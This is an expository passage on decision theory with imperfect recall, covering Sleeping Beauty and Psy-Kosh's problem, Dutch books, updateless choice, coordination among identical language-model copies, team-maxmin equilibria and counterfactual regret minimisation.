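The 70 comes from the 10 percent chance of heads, when this person is the only decider and a no yields $700. On tails, a single no among eight yeses yields nothing. Unanimous yes and unanimous no are therefore both sub-agent equilibria.

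The bad equilibrium exists even without the update. Suppose all ten people plan before the toss to say yes if they become deciders. If one of them switches to no, the expected donation falls from 550 to 130. If all ten plan to say no and one switches to yes, it falls from 700 to 355. These losses of 420 and 345 are half the differences in the table's rows, because each person is a decider half the time. When only one person's rule changes, the calculations before the toss and after the update always agree on whether the change raises the expected donation.

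But the update can lead the deciders to the bad equilibrium. A decider who assumes the others will reach the same conclusion, whatever it is, compares 910 with 700 and says yes. One who thinks the others vote independently should say yes only if each of them is more than about 71 percent likely to say yes.

Psy-Kosh's version had twenty people drawing marbles, and others have retold it with urns. One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. Everyone draws a ball from the same urn, and the group takes a bet only if everyone who drew green accepts it. *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* has the group gain $12 if the urn is mostly green and lose $52 if it is mostly red. The bet's expected value is −$20 before anyone draws, and +$5.60 to someone who has drawn green and expects everyone else to accept. In this version,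 accepting is better only if each of the others would accept with probability above about 95.5 percent.

*Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* uses the urns to argue that the standard methods are sound and that the apparent conflict comes from misapplying them. The table supports this for the probabilities. But as in the A and B example, the deciders can't use best-reply reasoning to determine which equilibrium to expect.

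### How the call came about

The same 90 percent would be useful to someone who decided alone. In a reply to *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, an outsider opens one door at random and then decides for the whole group. The outsider should say yes if there is a decider behind the door, for an expected donation of 910, and otherwise say no, for a donation of 700. The two cases are equally likely, so looking behind the door raises the expected donation from 700 to 805.

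Now suppose a host who knows the coin's result always opens a door with a decider behind it. There is a decider to show after either result, so the outsider learns nothing about the coin and should say no. The group is in a similar position because it hears from at least one decider in every run, even though each decider has learned something about the coin.

The payoff rule also affects the choice. Another reply divides the donation equally among the deciders and lets each one's vote determine only their own share. Voting yes is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = 110 to a decider, and voting no is worth 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = 140. The decider is still 90 percent sure of tails but now votes no, as the unified agent would.

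### Thirders and halvers

Philosophers disagree about how a decision maker should update its beliefs when it can act several times without remembering it. The standard case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

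Thirders answer ⅓, because over many repetitions a third of wakings follow heads. Halvers answer ½, because she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. Double halvers add that she should stay at ½ even after learning it is Monday.

Tewolde and colleagues state both rules for any decision tree. Generalised thirding gives each node in an information set a probability equal to its chance of being reached divided by the expected number of visits to the set. This gives the driver's ⅗. Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to whole runs. It discards runs that never visit the information set and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without giving extra weight to runs that visit it more than once. The driver reaches an exit on every trip, so this rule leaves the chances of the three outcomes as they were at the bar.

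### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Bets can test the two rules, but the result also depends on Beauty's decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only the bet at the present waking, while an evidential one assumes she makes the same choice at every waking. If Beauty takes a bet at every waking, it is settled once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so a planner on Sunday would weight the heads and tails results 1 to 2. The table shows the weights Beauty uses when she wakes.

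| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Double halving | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Causal thirders account for the number of wakings in their beliefs, and evidential double halvers account for it in the consequences of their choice, so both agree with the Sunday planner. Causal halvers account for it in neither, and evidential thirders account for it in both.

Either mistake can make Beauty accept bets that lose money however the coin lands, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halvers:

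1. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. The odds are fair, so she accepts.
2. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. A causal halver thinks this is fair too, and accepts every time.
3. On heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and gains 10 on the waking bet, for a net loss of 5.
4. On tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 at each of two wakings, again for a net loss of 5.

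If both bets returned one unit more, she would strictly prefer to accept them and would still lose 4 either way. An evidential halver refuses the waking bet, because she expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. A causal thirder also refuses it, because she expects ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10, or about −3.3.

A similar pair of bets guarantees a loss for evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty stakes 10 on heads at even odds. At each waking, she can pay 12 for a bet that returns 16 on tails. She expects to gain about 1.3 from always accepting (⅓ × (−12) + ⅔ × 8), so she always accepts. On heads she gains 10 and loses 12, and on tails she loses 10 and gains 4 twice, so she loses 2 either way.

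Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halvers are both safe from such bets. Let C(W) be the probability of a possible world W before any adjustment for the number of wakings, N(W) the number of wakings in it, and X(W) what a single bet pays there. As Conitzer sets out the proof, both accept the bet exactly when

Σ C(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

The same pairings keep a unified optimum stable in any decision tree. A strategy that evidential double halvers have no reason to change is an evidential equilibrium, one that causal thirders have no reason to change is a causal equilibrium, and every unified optimum is both. Tewolde and colleagues credit the general result to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's 2022 paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*

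An equilibrium can be stable and still be worse than another. Suppose the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem are copies of one agent and can't tell which of the ten they are. Evidential double halvers give tails a probability of 50 percent, compare 550 for yes with 700 for no, and say no. Causal thirders give tails a probability of 90 percent, so the earlier table applies to them and yes remains an equilibrium. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that such coordination problems disappear when the decision problem is additive. Causal thirders then always maximise their overall expected payout, while causal halvers sometimes don't. Dividing the donation among the deciders makes Psy-Kosh's problem additive.

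### What sure losses prove

A Dutch book reveals little if the bookie knows more than Beauty does. Hitchcock made this point with bets against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a return of 30 on heads, and on Monday only, she pays 20 for a return of 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way. But if she knows that the second bet is offered only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her confidence in tails then drops from ⅔ to ½, and she refuses the bet. The bets against causal halvers don't depend on such an advantage, because a bookie who slept and forgot along with Beauty could still offer them.

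Defenders of the two positions disagree about which decision theory suits the problem. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving and rejects causal decision theory here because that theory lets Beauty suppose that she might choose differently at another, identical waking. If that is right, Hitchcock's bets don't count against halvers, and thirders are open to a sure loss instead. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects instead to the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He finds that only thirders are safe under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run.

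*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* questions whether a sure loss shows irrationality. It describes a causal decision theorist and a partner who reasons the same way. Together they can lose money, even though each would have done worse by choosing differently alone. A sub-agent in a bad equilibrium is in the same situation. The loss shows that the combination of choices is bad, but it doesn't show that either agent has inconsistent beliefs or preferences.

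### Similar sub-agents with different information

Conitzer found a case in which evidential decision theorists are sure to lose, whether they are halvers or thirders. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Halvers and thirders agree that when Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and the second coin landed on "opposite" in two of them.

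Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on grey. In each white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin landed on "opposite". A causal decision theorist values the room bet at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist in a white room assumes that she would choose the same way in a black one, since nothing about the bets depends on the colour. She accepts because she expects an average gain of 4, from a ⅔ chance of gaining 9 twice and a ⅓ chance of losing 24. If the coin landed on grey, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the room bet. If it landed on "opposite", she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 18 on the two room bets. She loses 2 overall in both cases.

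She has left out the runs with a black room and a grey one because being in a white room rules them out. But accepting in a black room costs money in exactly those runs.

The deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem make the same mistake. Each knows their own name, so each learns something different from "I am a decider", and halvers and thirders both assign tails a probability of 90 percent. If a decider also treats their own vote as evidence of how the others vote, a joint yes appears to be worth 910, and the unified optimum is no longer stable. Evidential double halving avoids this only if a choice is evidence about choices made with exactly the same information.

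Conitzer considers this restriction implausible. Someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly should also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless there is reason to think the side matters. He also describes a version with two Beauties who have normal memories and share a bank account. They lose 2 in the same way, although he is less certain that a sure loss for the pair shows that either member is irrational.

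### Choosing the policy first

A sub-agent can avoid these problems by asking which policy would have been best before it learned anything, and then doing its part of that policy. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, is based on this idea. In Psy-Kosh's problem, "say no if you are a decider" is worth 700 and "say yes if you are a decider" is worth 550, so every decider says no. Beauty can evaluate her bets the same way, without deciding between ⅓ and ½.

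Armstrong (2011) developed a version called anthropic decision theory, which also covers agents who are not identical. It relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to the others' that become true if the agents hold them. If all the deciders believe they will answer alike, and they rank the answers by the odds before the toss, they all say no, which makes the belief true. Armstrong claims that agents who follow the theory can secure certain gains, but doesn't present it as the ideal theory of rational choice.

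*SUDT*, a simplified formal version of updateless choice, classifies Psy-Kosh's problem as a type of counterfactual mugging. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 on tails. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Paying is part of the best policy, but you only have to pay once you know that you won't get the $10,000. A decider who says no in Psy-Kosh's problem makes a similar sacrifice. Compared with a joint yes, a joint no loses 210 in expectation if a given person is a decider and gains 510 in expectation if they are not. A decider knows that they are in the first case.

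In the comments on *SUDT*, a reader objects that someone who knows which world is actual may not care about the others. The objection has some force for a decider who isn't bound to a policy, but less before the toss, when everyone would want all ten people bound to answer "no". A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly argues that an agent who foresees the conflict should modify itself to become updateless if it can. This gives the agent a reason to change beforehand, but not necessarily a reason to follow the policy if it failed to change in time.

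*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to judging beliefs by how well they work with a decision theory, because rules for updating have their own justification. A policy-first agent can accept this, report that it is 90 percent sure of tails, and still say no, because it doesn't use that number to choose among joint policies.

An objection in *Outlawing anthropics* is that the planner and the people in the rooms may want different things, in which case neither is inconsistent. That could be true if each person cared only about their own winnings. The objection doesn't apply to Psy-Kosh's deciders, who all want the charity to get as much as possible, or to the sub-agents of the agent form.

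## Identical sub-agents and independent random choices

In Psy-Kosh's problem, the deciders have to give the same answer. Other tasks require different answers, and identical copies of an agent may fail at them because they reason from the same information to the same conclusion. A unified agent can assign each part its own action. It can also make one random choice and apply it everywhere, while separate parts may have to randomise independently. Either limitation can lower the separate parts' payoff, even if they all share a goal.

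### Two copies that must differ

Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose task X or task Y without communicating. The payoff is 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. A unified agent assigns one copy to X and the other to Y, so it always earns 1. Copies that have the same information and follow the same rule each choose X independently with the same probability p, so their expected payoff is 2p(1 − p). The maximum is ½, which they reach when each tosses a fair coin. Without randomness, they always choose the same task and earn 0.

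Like the absentminded driver, the copies gain from randomising because one rule governs two choices in the same run. There are two better equilibria, in which the first sub-agent takes X and the second takes Y, or the reverse. The copies can't use either one unless each knows whether it is the first or the second.

With more tasks to choose from, the copies pick the same one less often. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that two copies choosing among K tasks pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K, and that the copies reach this maximum by choosing uniformly. Avoiding overlap is harder with more copies, and three copies choosing among three tasks all pick different ones at most 3!/3³ of the time, or about 22 percent.

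Knowing that the other is a copy doesn't help either copy. If one expects the other to choose X and therefore chooses Y, the other reasons the same way and also chooses Y. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact copies do as well as any shared rule allows if each assumes that the others will change their strategy along with it. In the two-task problem, the best shared rule is to flip a fair coin, so the copies still earn only ½.

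### Experiments with copies of language models

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models. Each model was told that the other players were running the same model, but the copies couldn't communicate and had no shared memory. In the two-player games, each copy received the payoff table and gave a probability for each of its two to ten actions. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

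A score of 0 means that the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. The best joint outcome scores 1 and the worst scores −1. Most models scored above 0 in games that reward matching. When the players had to choose different actions, several open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored below −0.5. In the two-task problem, a score of −0.5 would mean that the copies choose different tasks only a quarter of the time, as they would if each independently gave the same task a probability of about 85 percent.

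The two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well even when their copies had to choose differently. Copies that use the same probabilities can't score above 0 in the two-task problem, so these models must have used some difference between the copies. That difference was probably that one copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2. If so, the weaker models had the same information but didn't use it.

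Scores were lower in games between teams of two or three copies, which Sinishaw and colleagues ran only with the open-weight models. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of these models scored below 0 in most types of team game. In a game that rewards two teams for acting alike, the best score fell from 0.13 with two actions to below 0 with three.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people. Participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second had to give the same answer as an unknown partner, and a third had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

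| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentives, but their baseline rate of agreement was much higher than people's. Their written reasoning was usually broadly correct. When they had to differ, they mostly looked for obscure answers, but two copies can easily settle on the same one. In those cases, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 percent of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93 percent of the time. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

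The models could produce enough different answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 percent. It fell to 4 percent when one copy picked from a list and the other answered the original question, partly because the two copies followed different procedures. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, although it helped models without extended reasoning give different answers.

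Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helps copies to differ but tends to make matching harder. In all three tasks, agreement was lower at high temperatures and higher at low ones, though only the effect of low temperatures was statistically significant.

Matching isn't always easy for models either. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option, which is a poor way to match when the order of the options changes each time. The models did as well as people or better when the prompt asked for the option most culturally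 relevant to humans.

### Labels, roles and messages

Copies can divide work reliably if they have different labels and a common rule for using them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of a model that had to collect eight balls in ten steps. In one version, a copy could take a ball only if the other didn't choose it at the same step. At temperature 0, copies with the labels "Leader" and "Follower" never completed the task under an ordinary prompt. The labels distinguished the copies but didn't determine which balls each should take.

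Yuan and colleagues then added instructions for each agent to work out how to divide the task and take the part that matched its role. They kept these instructions fixed and varied the labels across three similar scenarios.

| Labels | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

Random choices were a poor substitute for labels. Even with the best possible random rule, unlabelled copies would finish in the minimum four steps only 27 percent of the time, which is the probability of avoiding a collision at every step (⅞ × ⅚ × ¾ × ½).

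Any difference between the copies can serve as a label, but it may hinder them when they have to make the same choice. When Yuan and colleagues showed the two copies the same targets in opposite orders, success with a standard prompt rose from 41 to 95 percent when the copies had to divide the targets, but fell from 97 percent to zero when they had to choose the same target. Each copy was apparently choosing the target at the top of its own list. The instructions to work out a division kept success above 90 percent in both cases, because the copies could agree on an order by sorting the targets by name.

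Matching can also require copies to play different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which two players have ten turns to choose the same lever, but the levers' labels are secretly scrambled. Opus 4.5 scored poorly when paired with a copy of itself but well when paired with a different model, DeepSeek V3.2. The recorded reasoning includes a plan to mirror the partner's choice. If both players do this, they keep swapping levers, but if one mirrors and the other keeps its lever, they match on the next turn.

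Copies without labels can create them by exchanging random numbers. Each copy draws a number and sends it to the other, and the one with the higher number takes X. If each number has 20 random bits, the two match about once in a million draws. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained agents to do this in the two-task problem. These agents succeeded every time, while agents that shared a policy but had no such ranking succeeded about half the time. Patil and colleagues trace the need for randomness to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without names cannot break a symmetry deterministically.

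Noise that the agents don't share does not replace this exchange. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with unstructured noise in a combat game, the agents never won. Two agents that draw random names may also draw the same one, and they have to communicate to find out. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) studies how quickly the risk of error can fall as agents use their communication channel more.

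Agents can also coordinate without messages if they can see collisions and try again. If two copies toss fair coins until they choose different tasks, the chance that they are still colliding after ten rounds is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) reports a similar process among 81 positions on a grid. A separate model call controlled each position. It received only the states of that position and its neighbours, and chose whether to roll a die. The number of conflicts eventually fell to zero, and the calls stopped rolling.

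### Kuhn's theorem

Labels let copies make different choices, but the copies need a shared random draw to correlate their random choices. A single decision maker with perfect recall doesn't need one, because by Kuhn's theorem it can get the same distribution over outcomes from independent draws at each information set.

Suppose a decision maker chooses L or R twice. Before starting, it draws one of three plans: LL with probability 0.5, LR with probability 0.3 or RR with probability 0.2. It can get the same result by making a separate random draw for each choice. It first chooses L with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. After L, it chooses L again with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and after R it always chooses R. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In general, the decision maker chooses each action with the probability that a drawn plan prescribes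 it, given that the plan matches its actions so far.

This requires perfect recall because the decision maker has to know which plans are still possible. If it has forgotten its first choice, it must use the same probabilities after L as after R. Under the original plans, it chooses L at the second step half the time. If it does so after either first choice, LL and LR each have a probability of 0.4, and RR has a probability of 0.1. RL also has a probability of 0.1, although it wasn't among the original plans.

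The reverse replacement needs less memory. A decision maker can make all its separate draws in advance and record the results as a single plan, as long as no run visits the same information set twice. The absentminded driver can't do this, because such a plan would prescribe the same action at both exits.

Without absentmindedness, a decision maker that faces only chance gains nothing by randomising. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, prove that the same holds against other players whose strategies are fixed. Randomising can help against an opponent who can exploit a predictable choice.

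### A team with an opponent

Two teammates each choose heads or tails, and an opponent guesses heads or tails. The team scores 1 if the teammates match each other and the opponent's guess is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

If the teammates can secretly toss one coin and both follow it, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, which guarantees them ½. They can't guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time when they match.

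If the teammates must randomise independently, choosing heads with probabilities p and q, the team's expected score is pq when the opponent guesses tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent guesses heads. The product of these scores is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. The team can therefore guarantee at most ¼, which it achieves when each teammate tosses a fair coin.

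If the opponent also guesses at random, this is an equilibrium among the three players. Each teammate expects ¼ from either action, since the other teammate matches half the time and the opponent is wrong half the time. But a unified agent would reject it, because having both teammates play heads would raise the score against this opponent to ½. The opponent would then start guessing heads, so the gain would last only if the team could keep varying its shared choice in secret.

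Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997. In it, the teammates randomise independently and choose the probabilities that give them the highest guaranteed payoff. As *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains, all such equilibria in a game have the same value, and no other equilibrium with independent choices is better for the team. Teammates who can communicate enough to coordinate all their actions can do as well as a single player.

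Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose both teammates always choose heads and the opponent always guesses heads. The team scores 0, but neither teammate can improve the score alone, because switching to tails would create a mismatch, which also scores 0. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) proves that the ratio between the team's payoffs in the best and worst equilibria can be infinite even in games this small, with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1.

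The price of uncorrelation measures how much a team loses by randomising independently. It is the payoff the team can guarantee with shared randomness divided by the payoff it can guarantee without it. In the heads-or-tails game, this is ½ divided by ¼, or 2. Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti later studied it in games where players act in sequence.

The advantage of a shared draw over independent draws grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose an opponent hides in one of ten places, and three searchers catch the opponent only if all three go to the right place. With a shared draw, they go to the same random place and succeed a tenth of the time. With independent draws, the best success rate they can guarantee is one in a thousand, which is 100 times lower. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* proves that with m actions each and n players, counting the opponent, this factor can reach mⁿ⁻² but never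 exceeds it.

Ratios can exaggerate the loss when both payoffs are small. Schulman and Vazirani instead measured the difference between the payoffs, which range from 0 to 1. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) reports that they showed a team of k members with m actions each can lose as much as (1 − V)(1 − m¹⁻ᵏ), where V is the value of the game with shared randomness. The heads-or-tails team loses exactly this much, which is ½ × ½ = ¼.

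### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

The forgetful penalty shoot-out has the same structure as the heads-or-tails game, but one player replaces the two teammates. The shooter must make two matching picks without remembering the first. In the version by Tewolde and colleagues, the shooter gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise, and the goalkeeper gets the opposite. Adding 1 to the shooter's payoffs and dividing by 4 gives the payoffs of the heads-or-tails team.

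With independent draws, the shooter can guarantee only ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. But if the shooter knew the goalkeeper's probabilities, the best reply would be to pick the goalkeeper's less likely side both times, which is worth at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. In an equilibrium, the shooter's payoff would have to be at most 0, because the goalkeeper plays a best reply, and at least 1, because the shooter does too. These conditions contradict each other, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

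The team of two does have an equilibrium because each teammate can change only one choice. Splitting the shooter into two sub-agents likewise creates an equilibrium in which everyone randomises evenly and the shooter's expected payoff is 0. The unsplit shooter would deviate from this equilibrium by picking the same side twice.

Deciding whether a game with forgetful players has a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the approximate version of this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers believe contains harder problems than NP. This holds even in two-player zero-sum games where neither player is absentminded.

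### One draw for the whole plan

Fox and colleagues restore equilibrium by allowing a single random draw before play begins. They use influence diagrams, in which arrows show what each decision depends on, and represent a mixed strategy by adding a node for the initial draw, with arrows to all of the player's decisions. The shooter can then draw "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability, while the goalkeeper also picks a side at random. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and the shooter's expected payoff is 1. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

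A draw over whole plans can take much more space to describe than separate draws at each information set. With ten information sets and two actions at each, a behaviour strategy needs ten probabilities, while a general mixed strategy needs 1,023 because there are 1,024 pure strategies. The decision maker also has to carry the result of the draw from one step to the next. A team can do this by agreeing on a random seed before its members separate, but the seed protects the team only if the opponent doesn't learn it.

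A shared random seed doesn't replace labels, because two copies that follow the same rule with the same seed will choose the same task. If the copies also have labels, the seed can determine which task the first copy takes, and the second copy takes the other. They then always choose different tasks, and an outsider can't predict which copy will do which task.

Shared randomness can also help players with different goals. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies and tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Fox and colleagues give an example in which the timing of this information matters. Alice is equally likely to be hardworking or lazy, and Bob must decide whether to hire her after seeing a signal from her. Sending the signal doesn't reduce her payoff. Bob gets 10 from hiring a hardworking Alice, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from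 hiring nobody. Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hardworking and 6 if she is lazy.

If the mediator gives each player a complete plan at the start, Bob never hires Alice, so he gets 6 and she gets 0. Suppose instead that the mediator picks one of two signals at random and reveals it to Alice only if she is hardworking. A lazy Alice has to guess and is right half the time. So when Alice sends the right signal, she is twice as likely to be hardworking as lazy, and Bob gains by hiring her. On average, Bob now gets 6.5 and Alice gets 3.5.

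## Which combination of choices training reaches

Separate learners can settle at a sub-agent equilibrium, but a problem may have several, and learners don't reach them equally often. In the A and B example, suppose each sub-agent repeatedly adjusts its own probability of choosing A to raise the expected payoff, with each change proportional to the slope of that payoff. If the starting probabilities are p and q, the pair ends at AA when p + q is above ⅔ and at BB when it is below. If starting points are drawn uniformly at random, 2/9 of them, or about 22 percent, lead to BB. If the sub-agents share one learned strategy, so that p = q, the third of starting points below ⅓ lead to BB.

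Learners that begin by choosing between their two options with equal probability are on the good side of both boundaries. In other problems, a partner that chooses at random makes the best combination look like the worst.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game. One learner picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell. Each average is an action's expected payoff against a partner who chooses uniformly at random.

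| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Column average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

Each learner keeps an estimate of what each of its actions is worth. After every round, it moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards the reward it received. It picks actions with higher estimates more often, and its choices become less random over time. At the start, both learners choose almost at random, so their estimates approach the averages in the table. Row 3 and column 3 have the highest averages, so the pair settles on the outcome worth 5.

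That outcome isn't an equilibrium. Once the column learner mostly chooses column 3, the row learner finds that row 2 earns 6, and the column learner then finds that column 2 earns 7. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's runs followed this path and stayed at 7. To reach 11, both would have to change at once. If the column learner chooses only between columns 1 and 2, row 1 earns more on average than row 2 only when the column learner chooses column 1 more than about 47 percent of the time. Occasional experiments with column 1 are much less frequent than that.

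Claus and Boutilier conclude that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but experiment less and less. Experimenting less also makes each step toward equilibrium slower than the last, so Claus and Boutilier doubt that the guarantee has much practical value in complicated games.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe their partner's actions. These learners estimate the value of every cell and track how often the partner has chosen each action. They learn that one cell is worth 11, but they still rate each of their own actions by its average value against the partner's past behaviour, so they make much the same choices as learners that can't observe the partner.

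An optimistic learner could instead rate each action by the highest payoff it can lead to. In the climbing game, the rows would then rate 11, 7 and 5 and the columns 11, 7 and 6, so both learners would choose the actions that together earn 11. Optimism works badly when there are two best outcomes. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the pair earns 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, but −10 if one chooses the first and the other the third. A safe combination earns 2. Purely optimistic learners kept mismatching. Learners that averaged the optimistic rating with the ordinary one reached 10 every time, though Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary. The method isn't safe for a learner that can't see its partner's action, because it can't distinguish a mismatch from bad luck.

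### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Splitting the learning problem is sound if one player with perfect recall controls all the information sets and the learner at each one is trained on the right quantity. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues developed such a method for poker, counterfactual regret minimisation, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A player's average regret R after T rounds is how much more it could have earned per round by using the best fixed strategy throughout, given what the other players did.

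The method runs a separate learner at each information set. In every round, the learner calculates how much more the player would have earned from that point by taking each action than by following its current strategy. It multiplies this difference by the probability that chance and the opponents allow play to get there, leaving out the player's own probability of going there. It adds up the results for each action over all rounds. In the next round, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals, or uniformly if no total is positive, a rule called regret matching.

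Leaving out the player's own probability of reaching a step lets a learner improve its choice there even if play never reaches it. In the example where Stop earns 1 and Go leads to a choice between L (0) and R (2), an ordinary learner at the second step gets no signal if the first step always chooses Stop. A counterfactual learner at the second step compares 0 with 2 whatever the first step does. If both steps begin with even odds, the second switches to R after one round. Go is then worth 2, so the first step switches to Go after the second round, and the player reaches the unified optimum.

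Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. With regret matching at each one, this gives

R ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, N is the number of information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. If Δ = 2, N = 10 and A = 4, the bound is 0.4 after 10,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million. For a player that faces only chance, this means that the average payoff approaches the unified optimum.

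In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players have an average regret below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues used this result to solve a simplified version of two-player poker with about 1.65 trillion game states, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. A perfect opponent within the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

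### Why the bound needs perfect recall

Without perfect recall, regret still shrinks at each information set, but the separate regrets no longer limit the overall regret. The climbing game shows why when one player picks the row and then picks the column without remembering the row. The second information set has three nodes, one for each row. The method ignores the player's own choice of row when weighting these nodes, so they get equal weight in every round. The column totals are therefore always −19, −23 and 11, and the player always ends up choosing column 3. The best row against column 3 is row 2, so the player settles on a payoff of 6.

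At that point neither information set has positive regret, but the player could have earned 11, so its overall regret stays at 5 per round. The outcome isn't even a sub-agent equilibrium, because switching to column 2 would earn 7. With perfect recall, each row would have its own information set for the second choice, so the equal weighting could not mix the rows together.

*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot et al., 2012) gives a two-player example in which the strategies stop changing after the third round while one player's average regret stays constant. It also identifies "well-formed" games, where forgetting is harmless. In these games, any two situations that the player confuses must have matching continuations, with payoffs and chance probabilities in fixed proportion. The opponents must also be unable to tell the two situations apart, and the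 player must remain unable to do so later.

In a simple poker game with two dice, for example, a player can forget the first roll and remember only the sum, because only the sum affects the result. This reduces the memory the method needs by 67 percent, and the guarantee still holds. If the payoffs match only approximately, Lanctot and colleagues prove a weaker bound with an extra term that grows with the mismatch.

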